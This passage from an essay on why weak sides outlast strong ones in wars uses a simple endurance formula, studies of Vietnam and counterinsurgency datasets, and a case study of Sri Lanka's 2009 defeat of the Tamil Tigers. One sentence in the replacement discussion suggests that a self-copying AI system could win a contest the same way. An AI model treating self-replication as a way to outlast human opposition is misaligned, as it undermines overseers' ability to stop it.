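None of these models includes a side that wants to continue but can't. Levin argues that a known limit on resources would end the contest immediately, since a side that is certain to run out first would do better to quit at the start. Real armies do run out of men and ammunition, sometimes after years of fighting, so one or both sides must have misjudged the limits.

There is some evidence that states fight up to their own limits without accurately comparing themselves with the enemy. *What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) applied a statistical method from the study of animal fights to 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003. Wars lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and also when the winner was stronger. If losers had judged their opponents correctly, wars against stronger winners should have been shorter. The result is suggestive at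 best, because the sample contains no guerrilla wars and a strong winner may also be one that has to fight far from home.

A deliberately crude formula, meant only as an illustration, combines will and means:

endurance = min(*V*, *R*) / *c*

Here *V* is cost tolerance. In the game it was the value of the prize, which usually affects cost tolerance but isn't the same thing. *R* is the total cost that a side's resources can cover, and *c* is again the cost per year. A side stops when its total cost reaches *V* or *R*, whichever is smaller.

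An external power with *V* = 10, *R* = 1,000 and *c* = 1 lasts ten years and leaves with 99 per cent of its resources unused. Insurgents with *V* = *R* = 50 and *c* = 4 last 12.5 years, so they win despite losing four times as much each year and having a twentieth of the resources.

If the stronger side instead believes it is fighting for survival, and its *V* rises to 1,000, its will no longer limits it. It could fight for a thousand years, while the insurgents still run out after 12.5. Any tolerance above 12.5 years would have been enough for it to win. In a close contest, a government that is slightly more stubborn or has slightly lower losses can reverse the result without any change in the kind of war.

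The formula also shows how much damage each side can take, relative to what it inflicts, and still win. The insurgents beat the distant power as long as their yearly losses are less than five times the enemy's, but they lose to the side fighting for survival unless they can inflict more than twenty times their own yearly losses, which very few insurgents could do. Escalation helps the distant power only if it raises the insurgents' losses proportionally more than its own. If escalation doubles the losses on both sides, the war ends in half the time with the same winner.

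These figures assume that the insurgents cannot replace what they lose. If they can recruit, capture or import resources worth *r* per year, their resources last for *R*/(*c* − *r*) years when *r* is less than *c*, and never run out otherwise. New recruits do not restore their cost tolerance in the same way, because earlier deaths still count against it.

| Situation | Stronger side lasts | Insurgents last | What stops the insurgents |
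|---|---|---|---|
| Distant power, *V* = 10 | 10 years | 12.5 years | Nothing; the distant power leaves first |
| Stronger side fights for survival, *V* = 1,000 | 1,000 years | 12.5 years | They reach both limits together |
| Same, and insurgents replace all losses | 1,000 years | 12.5 years | Will; they give up with their forces intact |
| Same, and insurgents also have *V* = 1,000 | 1,000 years | 250 years | Will, in theory |

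No war lasts 250 years at a constant rate of loss, so in practice a war like the one in the last row continues until something outside the formula ends it. The stronger side's most promising course is to close a border, cut off foreign money or separate the insurgents from the population that supplies recruits, so that they cannot replace their losses. Once *r* falls well below *c*, the insurgents' determination matters much less. If *r* is larger than *c*, the insurgents grow during the war and may eventually win by Mao's route. An AI system that can copy itself might win the same way.

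Replacement also answers another of McAfee's doubts. He thought that a budget limit described Vietnam and Algeria poorly, because the small side should have run out of resources but kept fighting. North Vietnam did have a budget, but it was renewed by weapons from China and the Soviet Union and by a new group of young men to conscript every year.

### How much did North Vietnam bear?

Before Mack's article, Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, treated a side's tolerance of losses as part of its power in war, alongside its ability to harm the enemy. On this view, the American strategy in Vietnam depended on a single estimate, the level of losses that Hanoi would find unacceptable.

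The political scientist John Mueller examined that bet in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980), which compares communist losses with those of states in earlier international wars. He estimated that half a million or more communist soldiers had died, well over 2 per cent of the pre-war population. That is roughly twice the share that Japan lost in battle in the Second World War, and Mueller found almost no precedent since 1816. His estimate may be low, since in 1995 the Vietnamese government put the number at about 1.1 million for 1954 to 1975. The United States lost about 58,000 people, or 0.03 per cent of its population.

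By Mueller's estimate, nearly nine communist soldiers died for every American. The insurgents in the invented example could tolerate losing at most five fighters for each enemy soldier killed, so the real difference in tolerance must have been larger, at least if American deaths were what mattered to Washington.

Mueller's comparison also makes the American mistake easier to understand. Planners who looked at earlier wars would have expected most states to stop well before this point. They probably misjudged North Vietnam's limit, but it is impossible to say by how much, because a side that wins never reaches its limit and its losses show only the minimum it was willing to bear. This makes *V* hard to use in forecasting. Defeat does not clearly reveal it either, since the loser may have run out of means rather than will.

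### What the formula leaves out

Governments often misjudge these numbers. Lindley and Schildkraut compiled a database of wars and found that the side that started a war won more than 70 per cent of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. They conclude that miscalculation has become the main factor in decisions to fight. That is reasonable, though an attacker may also knowingly accept poor odds if it thinks waiting would be worse. Misjudgement also helps to explain why these wars happen at all. If both sides in the first example knew that the distant power would leave after ten years and the defender could last 12.5, the distant power would do better not to begin. Political scientists who treat war as bargaining start from the same puzzle of why the two sides fight at all.

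In the formula, every past loss is a reason to stop. In the game theory, past losses are irrelevant, and a side that has already spent a great deal is no more likely to quit than it was on the first day. But people often become more determined because of what they have lost. Suppose that each unit of cost adds half a unit to the distant power's tolerance. It then lasts twenty years instead of ten and outlasts the insurgents. The insurgents may become more determined too, but they still run out of means after 12.5 years unless they can replace their losses. Anger and loyalty to the dead therefore prolong a war most for the side that has resources to spare. Kissinger described a diplomatic version of this effect when he said that sending half a million men had made Vietnam important.

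Both models also assume that each side loses a fixed amount per year, while real governments choose how hard to fight. McAfee notes that American commanders after Vietnam preferred to bring overwhelming force and finish quickly, as they did against Iraq in 1991, because they expected the public not to tolerate a long war. He replaced the waiting game with a tug of war, in which whoever makes more effort in a battle moves the front one step towards the other's end. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in a later paper with the same title, found that both sides fight harder as one of them gets close to losing, and that the effort needed to be certain of finishing off a side rises in proportion to how bad defeat would be for it. The front may also settle in the middle, where neither side thinks another battle is worth the effort. A defender fighting for survival is thus hardest to beat when it is close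 to defeat, and a distant power may reasonably stop short of that point.

Their model is less useful when an army collapses. A side that could in theory replace its losses may still lose most of its soldiers in a few weeks if each of them expects the others to leave. Germany was still attacking on the Western Front in mid-July 1918 but asked for an armistice in early October. Political will can collapse just as abruptly, as it did in Portugal, where a one-day coup ended a thirteen-year commitment. When a force is close to this kind of collapse, dividing its resources by its yearly losses will greatly overstate how long it can last.

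## Do wars since 1800 bear the argument out?

Mack thought there were too few asymmetric wars for a statistical test. Arreguin-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found enough by going back to 1800 and including colonial conquests, rebellions and invasions of small states as well as guerrilla wars. Most of his cases came from the Correlates of War database. To measure power, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's power. On this measure the United States had about fifty times the power of North Vietnam in 1965.

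Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the count to 200 wars up to 2003. The strong side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its share fell from 88 per cent before 1850 to 49 per cent after 1950. In the article he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, so weak sides probably won outright somewhat less often than these figures suggest.

Arreguin-Toft counts 143 wins for the strong side in 200 wars. The four half-century periods in his book cover 198 of those wars and 141 of the wins, so he must have counted the other two wars, Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, as American victories. He presumably treated each invasion as a war that had ended. But the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and American troops fought insurgents in Iraq for eight years, so someone counting today would probably score at least one of the two differently.

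### The objection to Mack

Arreguin-Toft read Mack as arguing that a state's power makes it care less about a war, that caring less makes it politically vulnerable, and that this vulnerability makes it lose. He doubted that power is a good guide to how much a state cares. In 1899 Britain went to war with two small Boer republics in southern Africa because its leaders believed the empire depended on India and the sea route to India depended on the Cape. In Vietnam, he argued, American leaders limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war, not because they thought South Vietnam unimportant. He attributed North Vietnam's resolve to nationalism and anger at the American bombing, and doubted that it came from being a weak state in danger.

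He also objected that Mack's mechanism needs time to work, but unequal stakes do not explain why some of these wars last for years and others end in weeks. He added that if unequal power produces unequal stakes, weak sides should have won about equally often in every period, since he had held the imbalance of power roughly constant. In fact, weak sides won more often over time.

The point about power is correct, but it weakens Mack's theory less than Arreguin-Toft thought. Mack did not infer a state's stakes only from its strength, which is why he treated Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel as separate cases. The Boer War arguably fits his theory, since Britain believed it had a great deal at stake and won.

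Arreguin-Toft's data also include many wars that Mack never meant to explain. In the Taiping Rebellion of the 1860s and the Hungarian revolution of 1848–1849, the strong side was an empire defending its own rule. The trend could therefore come partly from a change in the kinds of war people fought. Mack also had an answer on timing, since he held that stakes mattered only if the weak side refused to fight on the enemy's terms. Arreguin-Toft made that condition the main explanation.

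### Same and opposite approaches

Arreguin-Toft divided strategies into direct ones, which attack the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight, and indirect ones, which attack its will to fight. The usual indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare for a weak side and what he called barbarism for a strong one. Barbarism is the systematic violation of the laws of war, including killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps, and bombing their cities to break morale.

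When both sides fight directly, the stronger army should win quickly, as at Omdurman. When a regular army chases guerrillas, it finds few targets for most of its strength, and the war drags on until it loses political support at home. Bombing a country that defends itself with regular forces also takes a long time and tends to stiffen resistance, as the German bombing of London did. But barbarism can defeat guerrillas, because they depend on civilians for food, information and recruits. He therefore expected strong sides to win when the two sides' approaches matched and to lose otherwise.

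The data broadly supported this. Strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others lasted 4.9 years. Foreign help for the weak side did not explain the result, because weak sides that received none were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed as when they matched.

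The main difficulty is deciding which approach a side used. Arreguin-Toft split the American war in Vietnam into four overlapping contests. By his account, the United States failed in its bombing campaign against the North and in its attempt to hunt guerrillas with regular units. It succeeded in its battles against regular communist units and in the Phoenix programme, which killed members of the Viet Cong leadership. He classified the whole war as one in which the two sides used opposite approaches because he thought the guerrilla war had decided it.

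When strategies changed during a war, Arreguin-Toft coded the last combination. The Boer War therefore counts as a war of matching approaches, because it ended with Boer guerrillas facing British concentration camps, in which as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. He argued that this rule made his test harder to pass, because strong sides have more means to recover from a bad start and the rule leaves out their early failures. But the rule also makes the coding depend partly on how the war went. If a strong side keeps changing its strategy until one works, its last strategy will always look like the cause of its victory.

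The table compares the strong side's record with the share of wars in which the two sides took different approaches. The record comes from the book and the share from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars in the book | Strong side won | Approaches differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
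| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Both trends go in the direction Arreguin-Toft predicted, but the last column implies only about 22 wars with opposite approaches in two centuries, so the figure of 63 per cent is based on roughly fourteen victories by the weak side. The change in approaches is also too small to explain much of the rise in strong sides' losses. If the strong side had lost 24 per cent of wars with matching approaches and 63 per cent of the rest in every period, its loss rate would have risen from about 26 per cent before 1850 to about 33 per cent after 1950. It actually rose from 12 to 51 per cent, so strong sides must have become much less successful even when the approaches matched.

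Stakes and strategy may be linked explanations rather than rivals. Mack expected a side fighting for survival to use force with almost no restraint, and in Arreguin-Toft's scheme unrestrained force beats guerrillas. If high stakes lead governments to choose brutal methods, some of the effect of stakes will show up in the data as an effect of strategy. Arreguin-Toft did not recommend such methods. He thought they could win a war but always backfired if the aim was long-term political control, citing Algeria as his example.

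### Occupiers and vehicles

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected to putting such different wars into one test. They studied only insurgencies, and found 286 from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle, including at least 100 on each side. They scored each war as a win, draw or loss for the incumbent. A war was a draw if the incumbent conceded some of the rebels' demands, and a loss if it conceded all or nearly all of them. These scores measure the political result, so Algeria counts as a loss for France despite its military success there.

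Great powers beat insurgents in about 81 per cent of wars before the First World War and 40 per cent of later ones. For all other states the rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. It is hard to explain the whole decline by the weak will of distant powers, because many of the other states were new countries fighting rebels at home, where Mack's mechanism should hardly operate.

Lyall and Wilson blamed vehicles. Until the First World War, armies took much of their food and fodder from the people around them. These armies were often brutal, but they learned the local languages and quarrels and could find out who the insurgents were. Modern armies get fuel and spare parts from far away and live on large bases, so they know less about the population and punish the wrong people more often. To test this, they calculated the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army a year before the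 war. After 1917, states in the most mechanised quarter were about 50 per cent less likely to win than those in the least mechanised quarter.

They also found that states using more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars since 1945, while other states won 41 of 103. The helicopter figures are weaker evidence, because a government may send helicopters to a war that is already going badly. The prewar vehicle count avoids that problem.

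They then compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one vehicle for every 10 soldiers, and the 101st Air Assault Division had one for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 35,000-strong task force that included the 4th averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judged that the 101st learned more and did better, though they called the comparison only suggestive because they had interviewed few soldiers and the war was still going on. Both divisions fought for the same government, so national stakes cannot explain the gap between them.

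Lyall and Wilson also recorded whether each incumbent was a foreign occupier, which allows a rough test of Mack's distinction between fighting abroad and at home. After 1917, occupiers were about 59 per cent less likely to win than other incumbents, with other factors held equal. Lyall and Wilson found no such effect before 1918, but that estimate is very imprecise because it rests on 112 wars fought by only 20 states. It does not rule out a large disadvantage for occupiers in the nineteenth century.

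When Lyall and Wilson adjusted for countries with unusually good or bad records, the occupiers' disadvantage shrank by about two-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. But they had picked those countries by their results, and the bad performers included Portugal, Japan and Germany, which had all lost wars as occupiers. The adjustment therefore probably removed part of the pattern they were testing for.

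The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, which is only roughly estimated. For the change from foraging armies to mechanised ones, Lyall and Wilson's margin of error runs from a 33 per cent fall in the chance of victory to a 155 per cent fall, though no probability can fall by more than 100 per cent.

It is also unclear why occupiers do worse. Lyall and Wilson used occupation as a sign of how nationalist the insurgents were, while Mack would say that the occupier cared less. A foreign army may also find it harder to understand the people it governs. The data cannot separate these explanations. Distance alone does not seem to be the cause, since how far the capital was from the fighting made no significant difference after 1917.

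### Democracies and war aims

If distant powers lose because voters tire of war, democracies should do worse than autocracies. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, pointed out that most earlier studies had looked only at democracies and so could not compare them with autocracies. He matched democracies' wars with similar wars fought by autocracies, using the same 286 insurgencies, and found no significant link between democracy and either the result or the length of the war. This supports Mack's view that closed societies can lose political will too.

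Some research suggests that democracies win long wars less often than short ones. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) starts from that pattern and separates a selection effect from two other possible explanations. Under a selection effect, a government that chooses wars it expects to win quickly would win many quick wars, and its long wars would mostly be the ones it misjudged. Those wars would go badly even if nobody at home tired of them. The same problem affects any argument that infers exhaustion because strong sides tend to lose long wars.

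The political scientist Patricia Sullivan studied about 120 wars and interventions by the most powerful states since the Second World War. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, these states failed to achieve their aims in 39 per cent of cases. Sullivan separated aims that a state can achieve by brute force, such as seizing territory or overthrowing a government, from aims that need the target to comply, such as making it change a policy. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, which summarises her 2008 findings, interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that needed compliance lasted 36 months on average and succeeded less than half the time.

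This is a useful addition to Mack because a researcher can often identify a state's aim before the war's outcome is known. It also helps explain why distant powers sometimes win easily. If a state only has to destroy something, the weaker side's willingness to suffer hardly matters, but if it needs the weaker side to agree, that side can refuse for as long as it can endure the suffering. Aims do change during a war, though. The United States overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003 and then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept a new one.

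Sullivan studied powerful states intervening against weaker opponents, so her figures do not directly describe governments fighting rebels at home. They do suggest one reason such governments might do well, which is that destroying a rebel army takes less cooperation from the rebels than getting them to accept a settlement.

### Governments fighting at home

*Does Warfare Matter* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) found that irregular civil wars, in which rebels avoid open battle, last longer than other civil wars and tend to end in government victory. Rebels did better when they fought conventionally. This seems to contradict Arreguin-Toft's finding that guerrilla methods help the weak, but many of his strong sides were foreign powers that could go home, while most governments in a civil war cannot. A government at home can lose to an army that marches on its capital, but it is less likely than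 a foreign power to give up because of guerrilla attacks.

*How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research institute, examined 89 insurgencies. It found that modern insurgencies last about ten years, and that a government's chances of winning may rise slightly over time. Insurgents usually lost after a foreign state stopped supporting them. If the slight rise is real, long wars do not favour insurgents in general, and the belief that they do probably comes from the famous cases in which the government was a distant power.

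That study provides less evidence about distant powers. A reader commenting in Small Wars Journal pointed out that only 28 of the study's cases involved a direct external supporter, and objected that it had counted some wars as government victories although the colonial power left. Malaya shows why such wars are hard to score. Britain largely defeated the communist rebels and achieved its main aim there, but granted independence in 1957 while the fighting was still going on. Historians can reasonably call that either a victory or a withdrawal, and in a sample of 28, a few such decisions could change the result.

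RAND also published detailed histories of the 30 most recently resolved insurgencies, and *Paths to Victory* (2013) extended that work to 71 insurgencies since the Second World War. The researchers scored each government on a long list of practices. In the wars they thought most relevant, every government that won had cut the insurgents' supplies, adapted to its enemy, and shown commitment and motivation, while no government that lost had done all three.

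The result on commitment seems to support the idea that determined governments win, but the researchers knew who had won when they judged each government's commitment. A winning army looks motivated, and a government whose soldiers are deserting looks half-hearted, even if both cared equally at the start. Supplies are easier to judge because a researcher can check whether a border closed or a foreign sponsor stopped paying.

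### Measuring stakes before the result

These datasets record whether the incumbent was an occupier, what it wanted, or what kind of government it had, but none measures stakes directly. Deriglazova also tested an argument like Mack's on two databases of conflicts, and the reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly thought the numbers supported it. But her case studies were Britain's colonial wars and the American war in Iraq, where the strong side could leave. Such cases can show that distant powers lose political will, but not that they would have kept it if their survival had been at stake.

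In a proper test, people who did not know who won would score both sides' stakes before the war or early in it, using evidence other than speeches. The table lists some possible measures and applies them to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which would narrowly qualify as asymmetric by Arreguin-Toft's test. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and more than four times as many regular soldiers. Multiplying those ratios and halving the result, as the test does, gives about eight to one.

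| Measure | Russia in Ukraine | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Ukraine is a neighbour, but Russia had recognised its borders in a 1997 treaty. | France counted Algeria as its own territory and still left. |
| Ethnic kin | About eight million people in Ukraine called themselves Russian in the 2001 census. | Many of them did not want Russia to rule them. |
| Regime survival | Ukraine was not threatening to overthrow the Russian government. | A leader who starts a war may lose office if he loses it. |
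| Budget | Military spending rose from about 4 per cent of national output to about 7 per cent in 2024. | Spending shows willingness to pay, and changes with the fighting. |
| Polls | Roughly three-quarters of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they supported the army's actions. | People may be afraid to answer honestly. |

Researchers can score the measures in the first three rows before the war. Wartime budgets and polls reflect resolve more than stakes, but they still help if researchers record them before anyone knows the outcome.

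On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin said that the expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance, was "a matter of life and death" for Russia and threatened the existence of the state. Taken literally, this means Russia was fighting for its survival, but its conduct over the next year fits the claim poorly. Finland applied to join NATO that May, and Putin said that its membership was not in itself a direct threat. It joined in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Russia did not respond by invading Finland, and Finnish media later reported that Russia had sent most of its troops stationed near the Finnish border to Ukraine.

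Russia also fought at first as though the war in Ukraine were limited. The government avoided calling up reservists for seven months, then called up about 300,000 men, around 0.2 per cent of the population. In 2024 Putin said nearly 700,000 Russian troops were in the war zone, about 0.5 per cent of the population. That is a larger share than the United States had in Vietnam but smaller than France sent to Algeria. In 1942 the Soviet Union, which really was fighting for survival, spent more than half of its national output on the war.

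Dismissing Putin's claim as a bluff would have been just as wrong. Independent Russian journalists estimated that more than 150,000 Russian soldiers had died by the end of 2024, about 0.1 per cent of the population and more than three times the share that the United States lost in Vietnam. Russia kept attacking anyway. It offered large payments to volunteers, many of them from poorer regions, so the losses probably caused less trouble in Moscow than they would have under conscription. Russia mobilised far less than the speech suggested, but it fought on much longer than an analyst would have expected after taking the limited mobilisation as a sign that it cared little.

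The war in Ukraine is also evidence against Arreguin-Toft's theory. Both armies mostly fought directly, so by his theory the stronger should have won quickly. Instead, Russia was still fighting more than three years later, against a defender that received weapons and money from dozens of countries.

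## Why did Sri Lanka destroy the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after failing for two decades?

Sri Lanka comes closer to a controlled test than a comparison of hundreds of wars, in which each government fought different insurgents. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), who wanted a separate state for the island's Tamil minority, fought two stronger opponents on the same ground: an Indian force, which left in 1990, and the Sri Lankan state, which could not leave. The state also grew tired of the war and agreed to stop fighting, but it eventually destroyed the LTTE.

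### India's war, 1987–1990

Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese and Buddhist, while the Tamils of the north and east are mostly Hindu. After independence in 1948, governments that relied on Sinhalese votes favoured the majority, for instance by making Sinhala the only official language in 1956. Tamil groups took up arms in the 1970s. In July 1983 the Tamil Tigers (LTTE) killed thirteen soldiers. Sinhalese mobs killed hundreds of Tamils in revenge, perhaps thousands, and full-scale war followed.

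India, which has tens of millions of Tamils just across the strait, secretly armed and trained the LTTE until 1987, as Haelig (2017) recounts in *The Sri Lankan Civil War*. That year, as the Sri Lankan army was winning in the north, India airdropped supplies to the Tamil city of Jaffna and pressed the Sri Lankan government to sign an accord. The government promised the provinces some autonomy, and Indian troops arrived to collect the militants' weapons, which was supposed to take 72 hours. The LTTE refused to disarm, and by October it was at war with the Indian troops.

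The LTTE tried to hold Jaffna in open battle, lost it within weeks, and went back to guerrilla war in the jungle. India raised its force to at least about 70,000 men. About 1,200 of them died, roughly one for every 700,000 people in India.

These losses caused little protest in India, except in Tamil Nadu, the Tamil state, where many politicians sympathised with the insurgents. The strongest pressure to leave came from the Sri Lankan government. Ranasinghe Premadasa, who became president in early 1989, had opposed the accord and was fighting a second uprising, by Sinhalese radicals who drew support from anger at the Indian presence. He publicly demanded that the Indians leave, while his government, according to Haelig, secretly armed the LTTE to fight them. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi lost India's general election that November, mainly over a corruption scandal. His successor, V. P. Singh,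 withdrew the last troops in March 1990, and the chief minister of Tamil Nadu refused to welcome them home.

India's withdrawal only partly fits Mack's account of how distant powers tire of wars. India could easily have replaced the soldiers it lost, and it left because the war was not worth the trouble. But no large anti-war movement forced it out, and a peacekeeping force would have struggled to stay while Sri Lanka's government was arming the Tigers. Low stakes probably made it easy for Singh to agree to leave.

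The LTTE took over the areas Indian troops left. Its leaders feared Gandhi would send the troops back if he returned to office, so one of its suicide bombers killed him in May 1991 while he was campaigning. The murder may have prevented a second intervention, but it ended any prospect of Indian help for the LTTE.

### A state that could not leave, but could stop

War between the LTTE and Colombo resumed within months of the Indian withdrawal. It is debatable whether Colombo was fighting for survival. The LTTE wanted the north and east and had no plan to rule the Sinhalese, so a Sri Lankan state would have survived an LTTE victory. Pinney (2014), in *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?*, explains why many Sinhalese saw it differently. Sinhala nationalism treats the whole island as the homeland of Sinhalese Buddhism, so it counts any loss of territory as an existential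 threat, even if the government survives. Leaders also had reason to fear for their own lives, since the LTTE killed Premadasa in 1993.

These beliefs did not keep the country fighting. The army captured Jaffna in 1995, but the LTTE overran its base at Mullaitivu in 1996 and took Elephant Pass, the gateway to the Jaffna peninsula, in 2000. Mehta (2010), a retired Indian general who had commanded part of the peacekeeping force, describes how far the army had declined in *Sri Lanka's Ethnic Conflict*. Between 10 and 15 per cent of soldiers deserted, and about 65,000 deserters were at large at any time. By the late 1990s, weapons captured from the army made up nearly two-thirds of the LTTE's heavy equipment.

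In July 2001 the LTTE attacked the country's main airport and destroyed several airliners. The economy shrank that year. In December voters elected a parliament led by Ranil Wickremesinghe, who had promised peace, and in February 2002 he signed a ceasefire brokered by Norway.

The ceasefire left the LTTE in control of the territory it held. Pinney calls the result a "quasi-state", with its own taxes, police, courts and public services. In 2001, Sri Lankans argued about whether to keep fighting, and the side that wanted to stop won the election. Mack had not expected a country in Sri Lanka's position to have that argument.

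The ceasefire was possible because a government at war in its own country can stop fighting and leave the enemy in control of territory without recognising the loss. In late 2002 the two sides agreed to explore a federal system. The LTTE then proposed an interim authority under its own control, and President Chandrika Kumaratunga, a rival of Wickremesinghe, ended the discussion before his government had replied. But this kind of ceasefire is easier to reverse than a foreign power's withdrawal. Sri Lanka still claimed the north, and its garrison in Jaffna still depended on ships and aircraft. Any later government could go back to war, and had more reason to do so than India had to return.

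### What changed after 2005

Mahinda Rajapaksa, whose government destroyed the LTTE, won the presidential election of November 2005 by less than two percentage points. The LTTE had helped him win by enforcing a boycott among Tamils, most of whom would probably have voted for his opponent, Ranil Wickremesinghe. Rajapaksa made his brother Gotabaya defence secretary and put General Sarath Fonseka in command of the army. Both men survived suicide attacks in 2006.

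Accounts differ on when the government decided to seek outright victory. According to The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War*, earlier governments had fought to bring the LTTE to negotiations, and this one chose to annihilate it after the ceasefire collapsed in mid-2006. In Mehta's account, Rajapaksa held talks in Geneva and Oslo and tried to arrange a meeting with the LTTE's leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. Even the northern offensive of 2007 began as an attempt to open a road to Jaffna and weaken the LTTE enough to make it negotiate. Mehta thinks officials decided to destroy the LTTE when its resistance began to crumble, and later claimed that this had been their aim all along.

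Mehta's version seems more likely, because the early plans were to open a road that the army had already failed to open twice. If he is right, some of the government's famous determination resulted from its success.

The army grew from about 120,000 soldiers in 2005 to more than 200,000 by 2009, and desertion fell by half under Fonseka. The Diplomat reports that the army had struggled to recruit 3,000 people a year before 2005 but was recruiting 3,000 a month by late 2008, and it credits the government's effort to convince people that there was a peace worth fighting for. That probably helped, but by late 2008 the army had also cleared the east and was closing in on the LTTE's capital, and people join a winning army more readily.

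The government raised the armed forces' budget by about 40 per cent and spent roughly 4 per cent of national output on defence, a heavy burden for a poor country but less than half the share that the United States spent during the Vietnam War. China supplied about a billion dollars a year in grants and loans, and other states gave credit for oil and arms. The government also kept paying for development projects and cheap fertiliser for poor farmers, because it judged that people would support a long war only if the rest of their lives did not get much worse. It was therefore not fighting a total war in Mack's sense.

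The army also changed how it fought. Fonseka trained small teams to move through the jungle behind the LTTE's lines, kill commanders and direct air and artillery strikes. The army had 1,500 soldiers trained for this work at the start of the war and more than 30,000 by 2008. With more soldiers, it could attack in several places at once, so the LTTE couldn't move its fighters from one threatened point to another.

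### The last campaign

In July 2006 the LTTE closed a sluice gate at Mavil Aru in the east and cut off water to farmers downstream. The army fought to reopen it, then continued its offensive, and by July 2007 it had taken Thoppigala, the LTTE's largest eastern base. Haelig is probably wrong to say that this loss eliminated the LTTE's military capability, because the LTTE gave up the base without a major fight and the war in the north lasted another 22 months.

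The army advanced slowly in the north at first, with one column covering eight kilometres in eight months. In November 2008 it captured Pooneryn, from which the LTTE could shell the airfield that supplied Jaffna, and on 2 January 2009 it took Kilinochchi, the LTTE's capital. Prabhakaran reportedly told his intelligence chief that the LTTE had lost three-quarters of its strength and had to hold on until the international community stopped the war.

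In late April the British and French foreign ministers flew to Colombo to ask for a ceasefire, and Rajapaksa refused. China and Russia kept the war off the formal agenda of the UN Security Council. India mattered most, because it had stopped a Sri Lankan offensive in 1987 and was holding a general election in which Tamil Nadu would vote on 13 May. On 27 April the Sri Lankan government announced that it would stop using heavy weapons. Mehta says the army timed the final assault to follow the Indian election results on 16 May.

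By then a few hundred fighters and tens of thousands of civilians were trapped on a small strip of the north-eastern coast. The government rejected the LTTE's offer to surrender to a third party. On 17 May the LTTE's leaders tried to break out, and within two days the army had killed Prabhakaran and nearly everyone around him. The LTTE had relied to the end on outsiders losing patience with the war, and they did, but none was willing to use force to stop it.

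### Other explanations for the victory

Several of the causes have little to do with the government's resolve. The earliest is the defection of Colonel Karuna, the LTTE's commander in the east. He broke away in March 2004, during the ceasefire and more than a year before Rajapaksa took office, though The Diplomat dates the defection to late 2004. The LTTE attacked his force in April. Mehta says he took 6,000 fighters with him, and Pinney says 3,000. Many of them went home, so the government gained fewer men than the LTTE lost. But Karuna knew where the LTTE's bases were and how it fought, and his men are believed to have fought beside the army in the east, much as former rebels were used by Russia in Chechnya. His revolt also damaged the LTTE's main recruiting ground.

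Mehta thinks the navy did most to turn the war in the government's favour. The LTTE bought weapons around the world, kept them on cargo ships some 2,000 kilometres away and ran them ashore in small boats. Between 2006 and 2008 the navy captured or destroyed eleven ships carrying more than 10,000 tonnes of supplies, including 80,000 artillery rounds and 100,000 mortar shells. It sank the last of them in late 2007, near Australia's Cocos Islands. India and the United States supplied intelligence, and one of the patrol vessels was a former American coastguard ship. In terms of the earlier formula, the LTTE could no longer replace its losses and had to fight from shrinking stocks. Mehta writes that by mid-2007 the security forces expected to have an 18-month window to attack. Kilinochchi fell almost exactly 18 months later, but Mehta published this after the war, when it was easy to pick the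 estimate that had come true.

Foreign bans probably weakened the LTTE too, because it raised most of its money abroad. Thirty-two countries eventually outlawed it, many of them after the attacks of September 2001 made governments less tolerant of suicide bombers. The LTTE's murder of Sri Lanka's foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, in 2005 encouraged more countries to ban the group. The effect of the bans is hard to measure because estimates of the LTTE's income range from 50 million to 300 million dollars a year.

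The LTTE's choices also made it easier to beat. It defended fixed lines with regular units against an army perhaps ten times its size. Arreguin-Toft's theory predicts defeat for a weaker side that fights this way, but the LTTE had also fought openly in the 1990s, and had won at Mullaitivu and Elephant Pass. Open warfare became fatal to the LTTE only after the army had grown and the LTTE's supplies had stopped. The ceasefire may have made it harder to return to guerrilla war, because the LTTE ran courts and collected taxes in territory it would have had to give up.

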